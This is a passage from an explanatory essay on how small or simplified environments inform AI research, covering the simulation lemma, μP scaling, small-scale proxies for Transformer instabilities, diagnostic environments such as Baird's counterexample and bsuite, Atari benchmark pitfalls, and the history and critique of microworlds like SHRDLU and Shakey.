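where K_r is the largest error in a reward, K_p is the largest total error in the probabilities of one action, and δ is the range of rewards on the small board. On the board with the corner goal and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the averaging gives K_r = 0.05, K_p = 0.1 and δ = 0.85. The bound comes to about 8.65, although no agent can earn more than 1 on this board, so it guarantees nothing.

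The actual loss is zero. From any cell, the agent needs a fixed number of successful moves east and a fixed number north. Their order doesn't affect how long they take, so every policy that always moves closer to the goal is optimal. Ravindran and Barto point out that an approximate reduction can still yield the optimal policy, because the agent only has to identify the best action in each state, without knowing its exact value.

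### The simulation lemma

Researchers often keep the same states and actions but get the rewards or probabilities slightly wrong, as when a robot simulator uses imperfect estimates of friction. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the standard result about such errors, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, a paper on efficient exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma in the form that is now common.

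Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two settings differ by at most e in any expected reward. For any state and policy, the probabilities of the possible next states differ by at most d in total, adding up the absolute differences. An agent that follows the same policy in both settings then has values that differ by at most

e/(1 − γ) + γd/(2(1 − γ)²).

A d of 0.01 is a small error. If a robot's gripper always holds a cup and the simulated gripper drops it once in 200 attempts, the simulated probabilities of holding and dropping the cup are each off by 0.005, which adds up to 0.01.

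The proof starts with the error in one step. The reward may be wrong by e. The simulation also sends a share d/2 of the probability to the wrong states, and since every state's value is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this changes the expected value by at most γd/(2(1 − γ)). The same errors can occur again at each later step, discounted by γ each time, so adding them up divides the one-step bound by 1 − γ. The second term is therefore divided by 1 − γ twice, because a longer future gives more chances for a wrong transition and also increases how much each one can change the value.

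The quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Kearns and Singh show how many steps the agent must count before the rest of the future hardly matters. By their formula, the first 46 steps determine the value to within 1% of the maximum when γ is 0.9, and at 0.99 it takes about 460 steps. With e and d both at 0.01, the bounds are:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
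|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.5 | 33.8 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the lemma guarantees that the simulation's value is off by at most 5.5% of the maximum possible value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same simulation could be off by half the maximum. Restoring the 5.5% bound with the same reward error would require reducing the transition error d from 0.01 to about 0.0009. A simulator that is good enough for a robot wiping one door may therefore be inadequate for a robot running a household for a week, even if every step is equally realistic.

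The size of the rewards matters too. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma for rewards with any maximum, and the effect of errors in the probabilities grows in proportion to that maximum. If one outcome's reward is a hundred times larger than any other, a small error in its probability can dominate the result.

### What the worst case looks like

Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof exaggerates the damage over long horizons. It allows the simulation to misdirect another d/2 of the probability at every step, until it has misdirected more than all of it. They instead track how much probability the two settings still share. Each step preserves at least 1 − d/2 of the overlap, so after 100 steps with d = 0.01 the two settings still share at least about 61%. Their bound is

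1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − d/2)).

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of settings that reaches this bound, so no tighter one is possible from e and d alone. In the real setting, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the simulation, the reward is 1 − e, and at each step the agent has a d/2 chance of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. With γ at 0.99, the value is 100 in the real setting and about 66 in the simulation.

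The error is so large because the agent can never recover. With the same e and d, the simulated value would be about 98.5 if the second state returned the agent to the first after one step. So a researcher with limited time should probably spend it on modelling events that an agent can't undo, such as a robot breaking a window, rather than mistakes it can retry, such as missing a door handle.

The worst case also counts every state equally, including states the agent never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the errors over the states and actions a policy encounters in the simulation. Suppose the simulated transitions are wrong by d = 0.01 in one of every hundred discounted visits and right in the others. With γ at 0.9 and correct rewards, this version bounds the error at 0.009, whereas the worst-case lemma gives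 0.45. But the average applies to only one policy. If training produces an agent that behaves differently, it may spend its time in the states the researcher modelled badly.

Researchers often want to train an agent in the simulation and then use it in the real setting. Lobel and Parr show that this can double the loss, because the simulation may undervalue the best real policy and overvalue a worse one. With γ at 0.99, the agent could lose up to about 68 of a possible 100. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that improvements have to come from how researchers train their simulators, not from a cleverer analysis of the gap.

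The lemma has a more basic limit for studying learning, because it compares a fixed policy in two settings and doesn't show which policy a learning algorithm will find in either. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' three-action task, the algorithm swung between a perfect and a worthless policy even though they could calculate the setting's values exactly. A smaller setting that preserved all the values would still not help a researcher study these swings if it removed the confusion about memory that caused them.

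### Keeping ratios as sizes shrink

Engineers who test scale models solve a related problem by preserving a ratio. How a fluid flows around an object depends on the Reynolds number, vL/ν, where v is the speed of the flow, L is the length of the object and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, which is its resistance to flowing relative to its density. The Reynolds number is a measure of the fluid's tendency to keep moving relative to its internal friction. If two objects have the same shape and the same Reynolds number, the flow around them has the same pattern, as long as no other effect interferes.

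A model car at one tenth of full size therefore needs air moving ten times as fast. To reproduce a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the engineer would need to blow air at 300 metres per second. At that speed, close to the speed of sound, air compresses noticeably, which also changes the flow. Water has about one fifteenth of the kinematic viscosity of air, so the engineer could instead put the model in water moving at 20 metres per second. Water is much less realistic than air, but it preserves the ratio that determines the flow.

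Sometimes a scale model can't match two ratios at once. The waves a ship makes depend on its speed divided by the square root of its length, so a model at 1/25 scale should travel at a fifth of the ship's speed. To match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water, it would have to travel at 25 times the ship's speed. Engineers usually match the waves and calculate the friction separately. They can do this because they understand the equations of fluid flow well enough to tell which ratio the model doesn't match and roughly how to correct for it.

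### Training narrow networks to prepare for wide ones

Neural networks also have quantities that researchers must rescale with size. The most important is probably the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training. They can try many values on a small network but not on one with billions of parameters, so they would like to find the best value on the small network and copy it to the large one.

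With the usual settings, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network can fail on a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify small images and varied the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly or failed to train when they used the best rate for the narrowest.

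They explain the remedy with sums of random numbers. The sum of n independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has a typical size of √n. If a researcher multiplies the sum by a constant c to give the result a useful size, and 0.1 works best for 100 numbers, then 0.1 will be ten times too large for 10,000. But if the researcher writes c as α/√n and adjusts α, the best α is 1 in both cases, and 1 will be about right for any other large n.

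Networks need the same kind of rescaling, but for several quantities at once. Yang and colleagues use the example of a network with one input, n hidden units and one output. Let U be the list of weights into the hidden units and V the list of weights out of them. One training step adds a multiple of U to V, so the new output includes a multiple of the sum of the squared weights in U. That sum is about n. Widening the network from 100 to 10,000 units therefore makes this part of the output about a hundred times larger after one step. Dividing the learning rate for V by n cancels the growth.

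Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of such rules for a whole network. It specifies how each layer's initial weights and learning rate should change with width, so that a training step has about the same effect on every layer at any width. Under these rules, the best learning rate for the image networks stayed stable across the range of widths. Yang and colleagues also tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and copied its hyperparameters to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining.

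The smaller model is useful here because a theory specifies how it has to differ from the larger one. The theory mainly covers width. Yang and colleagues found that the hyperparameters also transferred across depth, batch size (the amount of data used in each step) and length of training, but they based this only on experiments with Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Greg Yang and three co-authors studied infinitely deep networks in a 2024 sequel, *Tensor Programs VI*.

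Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, do not transfer in this way. Yang and colleagues caution that their method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets. They mainly measured training loss, the error on the training data, so their results do not show that any particular behaviour of a small language model will appear in a large one.

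### Provoking large-model failures in small models

Teams that train large Transformers have reported instabilities that did not appear in smaller models with the same hyperparameters. Training began normally and then diverged, with the loss rising instead of falling. These failures are expensive to study at full size. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced two of them in small models by raising the learning rate.

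One of the failures occurs in attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the logits become very large, nearly all the weight falls on one position and training fails. Another team had fixed this problem in an image model with 22 billion parameters by adding qk-layernorm, which normalises the two lists of numbers used to compute each logit.

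Wortsman and colleagues trained models of many sizes at learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3. Without the fix, small models also diverged, but only at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower ones. That explains why researchers who kept the learning rate constant saw the problem only in large models. Raising the rate in a small model is a bit like speeding up the air around a model car, except that Wortsman and colleagues had no equation for how much to raise it.

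A small model may diverge for a different reason than a large one, since a high enough learning rate will ruin almost any training run. But the logits grew in the small models too, and qk-layernorm worked equally well there. With it, even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. The researchers also forced the logits in a 10-million-parameter network to particular sizes. Performance deteriorated when the largest logits were around 1,000, and by 10,000 the network did worse than a version with its attention and other intermediate layers removed.

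"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" used the trend in the largest attention logits of smaller models to correctly predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. The paper also reproduced a second failure, in which the output logits drift to very negative values, in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. A remedy from large-scale training worked there too.

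This is strong evidence for these two failures, but it doesn't extend to training instability in general, because Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and not the sudden spikes in loss that also disrupt large training runs. They also tested μP, mostly in a simplified version. It kept the best learning rate stable, as Yang and colleagues had found, but evidently not the point at which training fails, since the models were no less sensitive to a poor choice of rate and still needed qk-layernorm at high rates.

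They also found a problem that small models can easily hide. AdamW, the training algorithm they used, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which determine the direction the weights move. It adds a small constant, by default 0.00000001, to avoid dividing by zero. If the gradients are a hundred times larger than the constant, the constant shrinks the updates by only about 1%. If they are the same size, it cuts the updates in half. Gradients became smaller as the models grew, but nobody had thought to scale the constant with them. In the model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.3, the gradients had shrunk to about the size of the constant, and lowering the constant improved the result.

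### A small world with a smaller agent

Some phenomena may depend on the size of the agent relative to its world, not on the absolute size of either. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's Big World Hypothesis holds that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent. The agent can't store the right action for every situation, however long it trains, so it has to use approximations and keep revising them.

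A very small world can create the same need to keep learning. Suppose an agent has to predict a number that is 1 for a thousand steps, then −1 for a thousand steps, and so on. A light shows which phase the world is in, but the agent can store only one prediction. If that prediction is fixed, the best choice is 0, with an average squared error of 1. The agent does far better if it keeps learning, moving its prediction a tenth of the way towards each number it sees. It is then wrong by 2 just after a switch, then by 1.8, then by 1.62, and the squared errors add up to about 21 per switch, or 0.02 per step. If the agent could store two predictions, it could learn one for each phase, use the light to choose between them, and then stop learning.

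A researcher who wants to study continual learning can therefore use a smaller environment as long as the agent is smaller too. Dohare and colleagues did this in 2024 with a task called slowly-changing regression. A small network learns to reproduce the output of a larger one whose weights never change. Some of the inputs change only occasionally. The small network has too few units to match the large one on every input, so its best weights change whenever one of the slow inputs does.

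The task takes so little compute that it can be run for a very long time, which is essential because the failure it reveals develops gradually. Networks trained in the ordinary way became worse at adapting, a problem known as loss of plasticity. The learner had fewer units than the network it was imitating, so it had to keep adapting. With as many units, it could in principle have found one set of weights that worked for every input. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in much larger image-recognition networks, which is direct evidence that the result transfers in this case.

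However, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that deliberately limiting an agent can be ad hoc and difficult to implement, and may reduce the benefit of giving it more capacity. "Smaller" is also ambiguous, because an agent may have plenty of memory but too little time to compute, or the reverse, and these shortages could lead to different behaviour. The paper proposes making the agent part of its environment, which constrains it whatever its capacity, so the researcher does not have to decide how much to limit it.

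## Small environments built to isolate one problem

A researcher can start from a single problem and build the smallest environment in which it occurs, instead of simplifying a larger system. Patterson and colleagues explain how to design such a diagnostic environment. The researcher first names the issue that an algorithm is meant to solve, then builds an environment that contains little else or exaggerates the issue enough to produce a visible effect. Before running the experiment, the researcher predicts the outcome and should be highly confident in the prediction. One example from Patterson and colleagues is a small gridworld where the agent must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward, much like the task with the button and the cookie.

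An unexpected result can have dozens of causes in a complex environment, but in one with a handful of states, the researcher has a good chance of tracing it to a bug or a mistaken belief about the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues say that surprises are very common at this stage and can lead researchers to rethink the algorithm itself.

### Divergence with two states

The best-known diagnostic environments in reinforcement learning concern temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way of estimating the values of states. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the state the agent has left a little towards a target, which is the reward plus the discount factor γ times its estimate for the state the agent has entered. The step size α determines how far the estimate moves.

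This can go wrong with only two states. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The algorithm has a single weight, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w. The only move from the first state leads to the second, and the algorithm updates w after that move but never after a move out of the second state.

Suppose w starts at 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The second state's estimate is 20, so the target is 18. The first state's estimate looks 8 too low, and the algorithm raises w by a tenth of that, to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's estimate, to 21.6. The next target is 19.44, so the gap grows from 8 to 8.64.

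The same steps work for any values:

1. The target is 0 + γ × 2w.
2. The error is the target minus the estimate, 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w.
3. The new weight is w + α(2γ − 1)w, which is w multiplied by 1 + α(2γ − 1).

Here the multiplier is 1.08, so w grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates, even though both estimates would be exactly right if w were 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth. The multiplier exceeds 1 only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0.4, the multiplier is 0.98 and w shrinks towards the correct value. As with the faulty square in the gridworld, the choice of γ can hide the problem.

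### The deadly triad

The growth depends on three ingredients, and removing any one of them stops it:

- **Function approximation** means estimating values with shared weights instead of a separate table entry for each state. With separate entries, raising the first estimate would leave the second at 20. The first would settle at 18, which is wrong but stable.
- **Bootstrapping** means using the algorithm's own estimates as targets. If the algorithm waited for the actual rewards, the target would be 0 and every update would multiply w by 0.9.
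- **Off-policy learning** means learning about one policy from data that another policy produced. If the agent leaves the second state only through actions that the policy under study would never take, the algorithm ignores those moves. Suppose the agent followed the policy under study instead, and its next move ended the run. The algorithm would then update w after that move too. The estimate is 2w and the target 0, and because w counts double in this estimate, the update subtracts α × 2 × 2w. That multiplies w by 0.6, so the two updates together multiply it by about 0.65.

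Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard introductory textbook, named this combination the deadly triad. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), value learning can diverge when all three are present.

The two-state example exaggerates the problem by never updating the second state, but a milder imbalance also makes w grow. If the algorithm updates w seven times after the first move for every update after the second, w grows because 1.08⁷ × 0.6 is about 1.03. If the ratio is six to one, w shrinks.

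The example is incomplete because it doesn't specify where the agent goes after the second state. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave a complete system, now known as Baird's counterexample, with seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state and the other to one of the first six at random. The agent chooses its actions so that it visits all seven states equally often, but the policy under study always goes to the seventh. The value estimate for each of the first six states is a shared weight plus twice the state's own weight. The estimate for the seventh is twice the shared weight plus its own weight.

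Every reward is again zero. With eight weights for seven states, the algorithm could represent the true values exactly in many ways, yet the weights diverge at any positive step size. They also diverge when the algorithm replaces sampled moves with exact averages, so random sampling isn't the cause. If the algorithm instead updates each state as often as the policy under study visits it, the estimates converge.

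### Surprises in Baird's counterexample

Patterson and colleagues call Baird's counterexample an ideal diagnostic environment because the experimenter should be quite sure that TD learning will diverge on it. But researchers have found common techniques that seem to prevent this.

One of them is a target network, a copy of the weights that the algorithm uses only to compute targets and refreshes periodically. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) reports that the weights still diverged when the algorithm refreshed the copy every 5 or 10 updates, but converged when it waited for 500 or more. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) reports that, on the same example, algorithms with a target network converged even without a penalty on large weights. Patterson and colleagues wrote that no theory suggested target networks should help here, but the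 2023 paper offers one.

Waiting longer between refreshes of the copy helps for roughly this reason. If the copy stays fixed long enough, the eight weights can fit all seven targets exactly. Each target is γ times the old estimate for the seventh state, and γ is usually 0.99 in this example, so each refresh then shrinks that estimate by 1%.

Target networks fail on the two-state fragment. With w at 10, the target is fixed at 18, and w climbs towards it. The next refresh raises the target to nearly 32.4, and w climbs again. If the wait between refreshes is long, w grows by a factor of nearly 1.8 each time. Target networks can prevent divergence on Baird's counterexample because it has enough weights to fit every state separately. Realistic problems rarely do, so success on the counterexample is weak evidence that target networks prevent this kind of divergence in general.

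Some algorithms that adapt each weight's step size during training also help. *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (2019) introduces one called AdaGain, which prevented the incorrect generalization by reducing the step size for the redundant weight. Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, also reduced that step size, but the other step sizes fell and then grew again, and the estimates never became accurate. A third method, SMD, still diverged with the best settings the researchers found, though extremely slowly.

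Emphatic TD, which changes how much each update counts, should in theory converge on Baird's counterexample. Patterson and colleagues report that in practice its updates vary so much that it converges very poorly and needs careful tuning. Gradient TD algorithms do solve the divergence, but Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, notes that they still converge very slowly on this example, for reasons that researchers did not understand well. Seven states were enough to show that an algorithm proven to converge eventually may still not be useful. Researchers still use the example for this purpose. *R-GTD* (2026) compares the final errors of several off-policy methods on it over 30 runs.

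The triad also causes trouble in large networks, but the effect is usually less severe than in the small examples. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and its usual training method has all three ingredients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines when the combination harms such networks. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes the usual result as "soft divergence", in which the estimates become unrealistically large but do not grow without limit.

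### Tests of exploration and memory

Researchers have built similar environments for other problems. RiverSwim tests exploration, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. The agent is in a river, represented as a short row of states. Swimming with the current is easy and leads to a small reward at one end. Swimming against it often fails, but there is a much larger reward at the other end. An agent that explores too little finds the small reward and keeps collecting it instead of looking for the larger one. Patterson and colleagues recommend RiverSwim to researchers who suspect that an algorithm has this weakness, since using an existing environment saves them from designing one.

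RiverSwim has a fixed size, so it shows whether an agent copes with one level of difficulty but not how quickly its performance declines as the problem gets harder. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* with bsuite, a collection of small experiments with adjustable difficulty. Each experiment should target one key issue, leave out confounding factors, challenge current agents, show how they scale, and run in under 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

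Deep Sea, one of the exploration tests, is a square grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that moves right every time gets a reward of 1 at the end. Until it finds that reward, all its experience favors going left. An agent acting at random finds it with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about once in 1,000 attempts on a grid of size 10 and once in 10¹⁵ on a grid of size 50. Osband and colleagues tested three algorithms on sizes from 10 to 50. Only Bootstrapped DQN, designed for efficient exploration, performed well on the larger grids.

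Another test measures how long an agent can remember a single bit. The agent sees +1 or −1 at the first step, sees only a clock after that, and has to repeat the number at the last step. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which have no memory, learned nothing once the sequence was longer than one step, so this test requires memory, unlike most of Paischer and colleagues' MiniGrid tasks. A2C, which used a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next, did well on sequences of up to 30 steps but did about as well as random guessing on longer ones.

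The adjustable length helps to explain this result. A2C's training method propagated errors back through only 30 steps, so the network could not learn a connection across a longer gap. A test fixed at length 20 would have shown that A2C has memory, and one fixed at length 40 would have suggested that it has none, but neither would have identified the training method as the cause.

Osband and colleagues compare these experiments to the "unit tests" programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. They say bsuite is not a leaderboard to climb, though they give each result a score between 0 and 1 for quick comparison.

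### Why Atari rankings are unstable

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks that researchers use to compare methods by score. In reinforcement learning, the most popular one is probably the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of around 60 Atari games. Researchers typically train several algorithms on some of these games and rank the algorithms by average score.

Agents traditionally train for 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play at 60 frames per second. A newer version of the benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames, a little under two hours. Patterson and colleagues report that shortening the experiments changes the ranking of agents dramatically. They say it remains unclear whether Atari 100k measures something new and interesting or merely favours agents that learn very aggressively, for instance with a large learning rate, because the run ends before their training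 can diverge.

The subset of games used can also change which algorithm performs better. Castro (2025) showed this in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* by comparing DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN.

Castro also points out that researchers define algorithms mathematically, for Markov decision processes, but test them on software that matches the mathematics only loosely. In Atari games, a single picture of the screen isn't the full state, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The usual software therefore gives the agent the last four pictures, and it also repeats each of the agent's actions for four frames. These choices have a big effect on DQN's scores. Castro concludes that the benchmark is partially observable.

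Other, less noticed settings also change the problem. Researchers commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. In games that give the player several lives, two popular software libraries end the run by default when the player loses one, while two others don't. Two teams that both report results on Atari may therefore have trained their agents on different problems.

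Castro recommends that researchers state exactly how their software corresponds to the formal problem and report the discount factors used in training and evaluation. He also recommends justifying the length of the experiment, tuning algorithms on different games from those used for comparison, and analysing each game separately. He still thinks Atari is useful for studying how algorithms behave, even though agents now play many of the games at superhuman levels.

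Code and mathematical description differ much less in a diagnostic environment. A researcher can write down every state, probability and reward in Baird's counterexample on half a page. The algorithm's code can still differ from its mathematical description because it has step sizes, starting weights and other settings that the mathematics doesn't specify.

### Reasons for failure and rankings

Patterson and colleagues argue that insights into why an algorithm behaves as it does tend to generalize better than rankings. A ranking implies that anyone whose environment is similar to the benchmark should use the winning algorithm. But it doesn't specify what counts as similar, and a few Atari games are a small, biased sample of the problems an algorithm might be used on. An explanation of a failure can include the conditions under which it occurs. Experts in a field then have to judge whether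 those conditions hold in their own problem.

Suppose an engineer wants to train a controller for a data centre's cooling system using records of how human operators ran it. Knowing about the deadly triad is much more useful here than knowing that Rainbow beats DQN on Atari, because it gives the engineer three things to check: whether the controller estimates values with shared weights, whether it learns from its own estimates, and whether the operators followed a different policy from the one it is learning about. If all three are true, the estimates may diverge. The two-state arithmetic is a reason to also check whether the records contain very few moves out of states that the new controller would visit often. This could happen if the operators almost never let the building get as warm as the controller would.

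The engineer needs to know the building to make this last check, so under this argument people outside AI research do an important part of the work. They may get it wrong, because a condition that is obvious in a two-state system can be hard to recognise in a large one.

Patterson and colleagues support their claim mainly with the deadly triad, an insight they say has aged well. They don't systematically compare how well explanations and rankings have held up. The triad has also needed refinement, as later work added conditions on the environment and the kind of function approximation. Their argument is still convincing, because a researcher can correct a stated condition when an exception turns up, as happened with target networks. When a ranking reverses on a new set of games, a researcher can't tell from the scores alone what to correct.

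### Environments that flatter their designers

Starbuck objects that builders can adjust a simulation to get the result they want. The objection also applies to diagnostic environments, since the people who build them usually have an algorithm to promote. Castro warns of this experimenter bias in many recent collections of environments built specifically for reinforcement learning. He prefers independently developed environments, such as Atari games, which professional designers made for people to enjoy.

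The objection has little force against a counterexample. If someone claims that an algorithm always converges, a single case of divergence refutes the claim, however contrived it is and whatever its designer wanted. The objection is much stronger when a researcher claims that an established method has a practical weakness that a new one fixes. Patterson and colleagues note that one working setting is enough to show that the new method can solve the problem, but to show that the old method fails, the researcher has to rule out that it would have succeeded with other settings.

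Testing a baseline with settings tuned for another environment can make a new algorithm look better than it is. In Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, DQN with such settings looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm, which was a simple learner built on the same principles. DQN performed much better once it was retuned for the game.

They found a similar problem in published work when they tried to reproduce a comparison between two algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and DDPG, on a simulated running robot. Their average for Soft Actor-Critic matched the published one only after they added an initial phase of 10,000 random actions, which the original paper had not mentioned. When neither algorithm had the random phase, properly tuned DDPG was competitive with Soft Actor-Critic, and probably better.

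Patterson and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- State the expected result before running the experiment, and report the outcome even if it is unfavourable.
- Spend extra effort on the established method, and try at least as many settings for it as for the new one.
- When comparing performance, choose an environment where the established method's own designers reported good results, because they had every reason to tune it well there.
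- Give the new method a deliberate handicap, such as a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage is probably real.
- Include an agent that acts at random, and perhaps one with information the others lack, to show what counts as a good score.

Patterson and colleagues are wary of changes to established environments. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A popular software package began stopping each attempt after 200 steps to improve the performance of neural networks. They consider that limit aggressive and recommend at least 10,000 steps, because stopping early can make exploration easier. A researcher studying exploration in the shortened version may have removed part of the problem. They object less to a new diagnostic environment that researchers use once to make a conceptual point, since its narrow purpose is clear.

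Using independently developed games, as Castro prefers, avoids some of the designer's bias but gives researchers less control. Nobody designed an Atari game to isolate one problem, so a low score may reflect poor exploration, a lack of memory or unstable value estimates. Castro doesn't reject small environments, and he cites his earlier work with Johan Obando-Ceron, in which they argued that carefully designed experiments in such environments can yield insights that transfer to the full set of Atari games.

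## Simplifications that removed the problem

A diagnostic environment is useful only if it still contains the problem its designer wanted to isolate. Critics have accused two AI research programmes of leaving out the hard part of the problem. In the first, from the mid-1960s, researchers wrote programs for tiny artificial worlds and hoped to extend them step by step to the everyday world. In the second, which came later, theorists defined agents with unlimited computing power and hoped to learn from them about agents that run on real machines.

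### SHRDLU and Shakey

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks. *SHRDLU the Robot* explains that the arm and the table existed only in the computer, which drew them on a television screen. Typing in English, users could tell the program to put a pyramid on the big red cube, ask for the colour of the biggest cylinder that wasn't on the table, or ask why it had moved a block.

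To carry out an order, SHRDLU analysed the sentence's grammar, searched its list of objects for one that matched the description, and planned the moves, such as clearing the top of a cube before putting something on it. The small world made each step easier. The list of objects was complete, so if the table held only one big red cube, "the big red cube" could only refer to that cube.

Shakey was a physical robot, an electronics rack on wheels with a camera and a rangefinder on top. The Stanford Research Institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972. According to Nilsson's *Shakey The Robot* (1984), it could do tasks that required planning, route-finding and rearranging simple objects. Its surroundings were real but carefully prepared. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, one of the builders, describes half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks. The team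 painted the blocks so that the low-resolution camera could pick out their edges while the laser rangefinder still got a reflection. Dark baseboards helped the robot correct its estimate of its position.

The project still produced methods that people use outside those rooms. One of them, A*, always finds the shortest route through a network of places, as long as the estimate that guides its search never exceeds the true remaining distance, and the proof of this doesn't depend on painted blocks. Because the team worked with a physical robot, they also had to deal with actions that fail, a problem that a planner on paper doesn't have. They wrote PLANEX, a program that monitored each plan as the robot carried it out and, when something went wrong, replanned from there, reusing parts of the old plan where it could.

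### Why Minsky and Papert defended small worlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led this line of research at MIT, acknowledged the limits of such programs in a funding proposal to the US Defense Department's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). They conceded that AI did well by human standards on puzzles and games but hardly approached the competence of a small child once a task involved space, time, economics or people's desires. Their vision programs worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows and reflections.

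They nevertheless thought that small worlds, or microworlds, were a way to reach common sense, because people also think with simple models that are literally false. Their example was an engineer analysing a physical system:

1. The engineer assumes that all the parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction.
2. The equations then give an absurd result, in which the system resists disturbance infinitely at one frequency.
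3. The engineer recognises this as a sign that the real system has a resonance near that frequency.
4. The engineer adds damping to the model and studies only that range of frequencies, knowing that the new model is probably wrong elsewhere.

Minsky and Papert wanted to build many small models of this kind and learn how to combine them. This is a good defence for engineering, but it relies heavily on the third step. The engineer knows how the simple model tends to fail, so even an absurd answer is informative. A program that had only the first model would report the infinite resistance as a fact.

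### Why the small worlds did not add up

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argue that microworlds are "isolated meaningless domains" that nobody could combine into the everyday world. They distinguish a "universe", which is a set of related facts, from a "world", which is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that makes sense of what people do, such as the world of business or the theatre. Physicists can start with a simple isolated system and gradually add to it because the same laws govern the part and the whole. The world of business, however, presupposes everyday life rather than being one of its components, since nobody could understand a sale without some grasp of wanting and owning things.

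*John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (The Universe of Discourse, 2026) retells an imaginary conversation that the philosopher used in 1985 to illustrate the difficulty. A user offers to trade SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block, but the word "trade" isn't in the program's vocabulary. The user explains that a trade is a free exchange of property, but "free" isn't in its vocabulary either. Explaining "free" requires the word "act", which in turn requires "people". Even a childish reply to the offer would require some understanding that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first.

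The comparison with the engineer fails here. An engineer can restore friction by adding a term to an equation, but nobody knew what to add to the blocks world to make a block somebody's property.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also claimed that the problem of common sense had blocked all progress in theoretical AI for a decade. Language models have since made a great deal of progress on it. The Universe of Discourse asked Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to imagine a blocks world and then made it Haugeland's offer. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a red block to the scene anyway. It agreed to the trade after The Universe of Discourse suggested designating the gun as Claude's.

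One informal conversation proves little, but the way such models acquire this ability supports the critics' diagnosis. The models learn from text about almost everything people write about, and nobody built them by enlarging a blocks world. But the result counts against the conclusion that computers could never handle such an offer. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves had suggested that common sense might require pattern recognition, which neural networks are good at.

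### Brooks on who does the abstracting

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks was more concerned about perception. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he looked back at Shakey and two later robots, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. All three worked in mostly static surroundings that people had partly prepared for them. In Shakey's experiments, a "gremlin" would secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Only the sun's angle changed around the Cart, and the moving shadows made it fail. The builders had assumed, at least implicitly, that they could solve the static case first and then go on to a changing world. According to Brooks, none of these systems was ever extended in that way.

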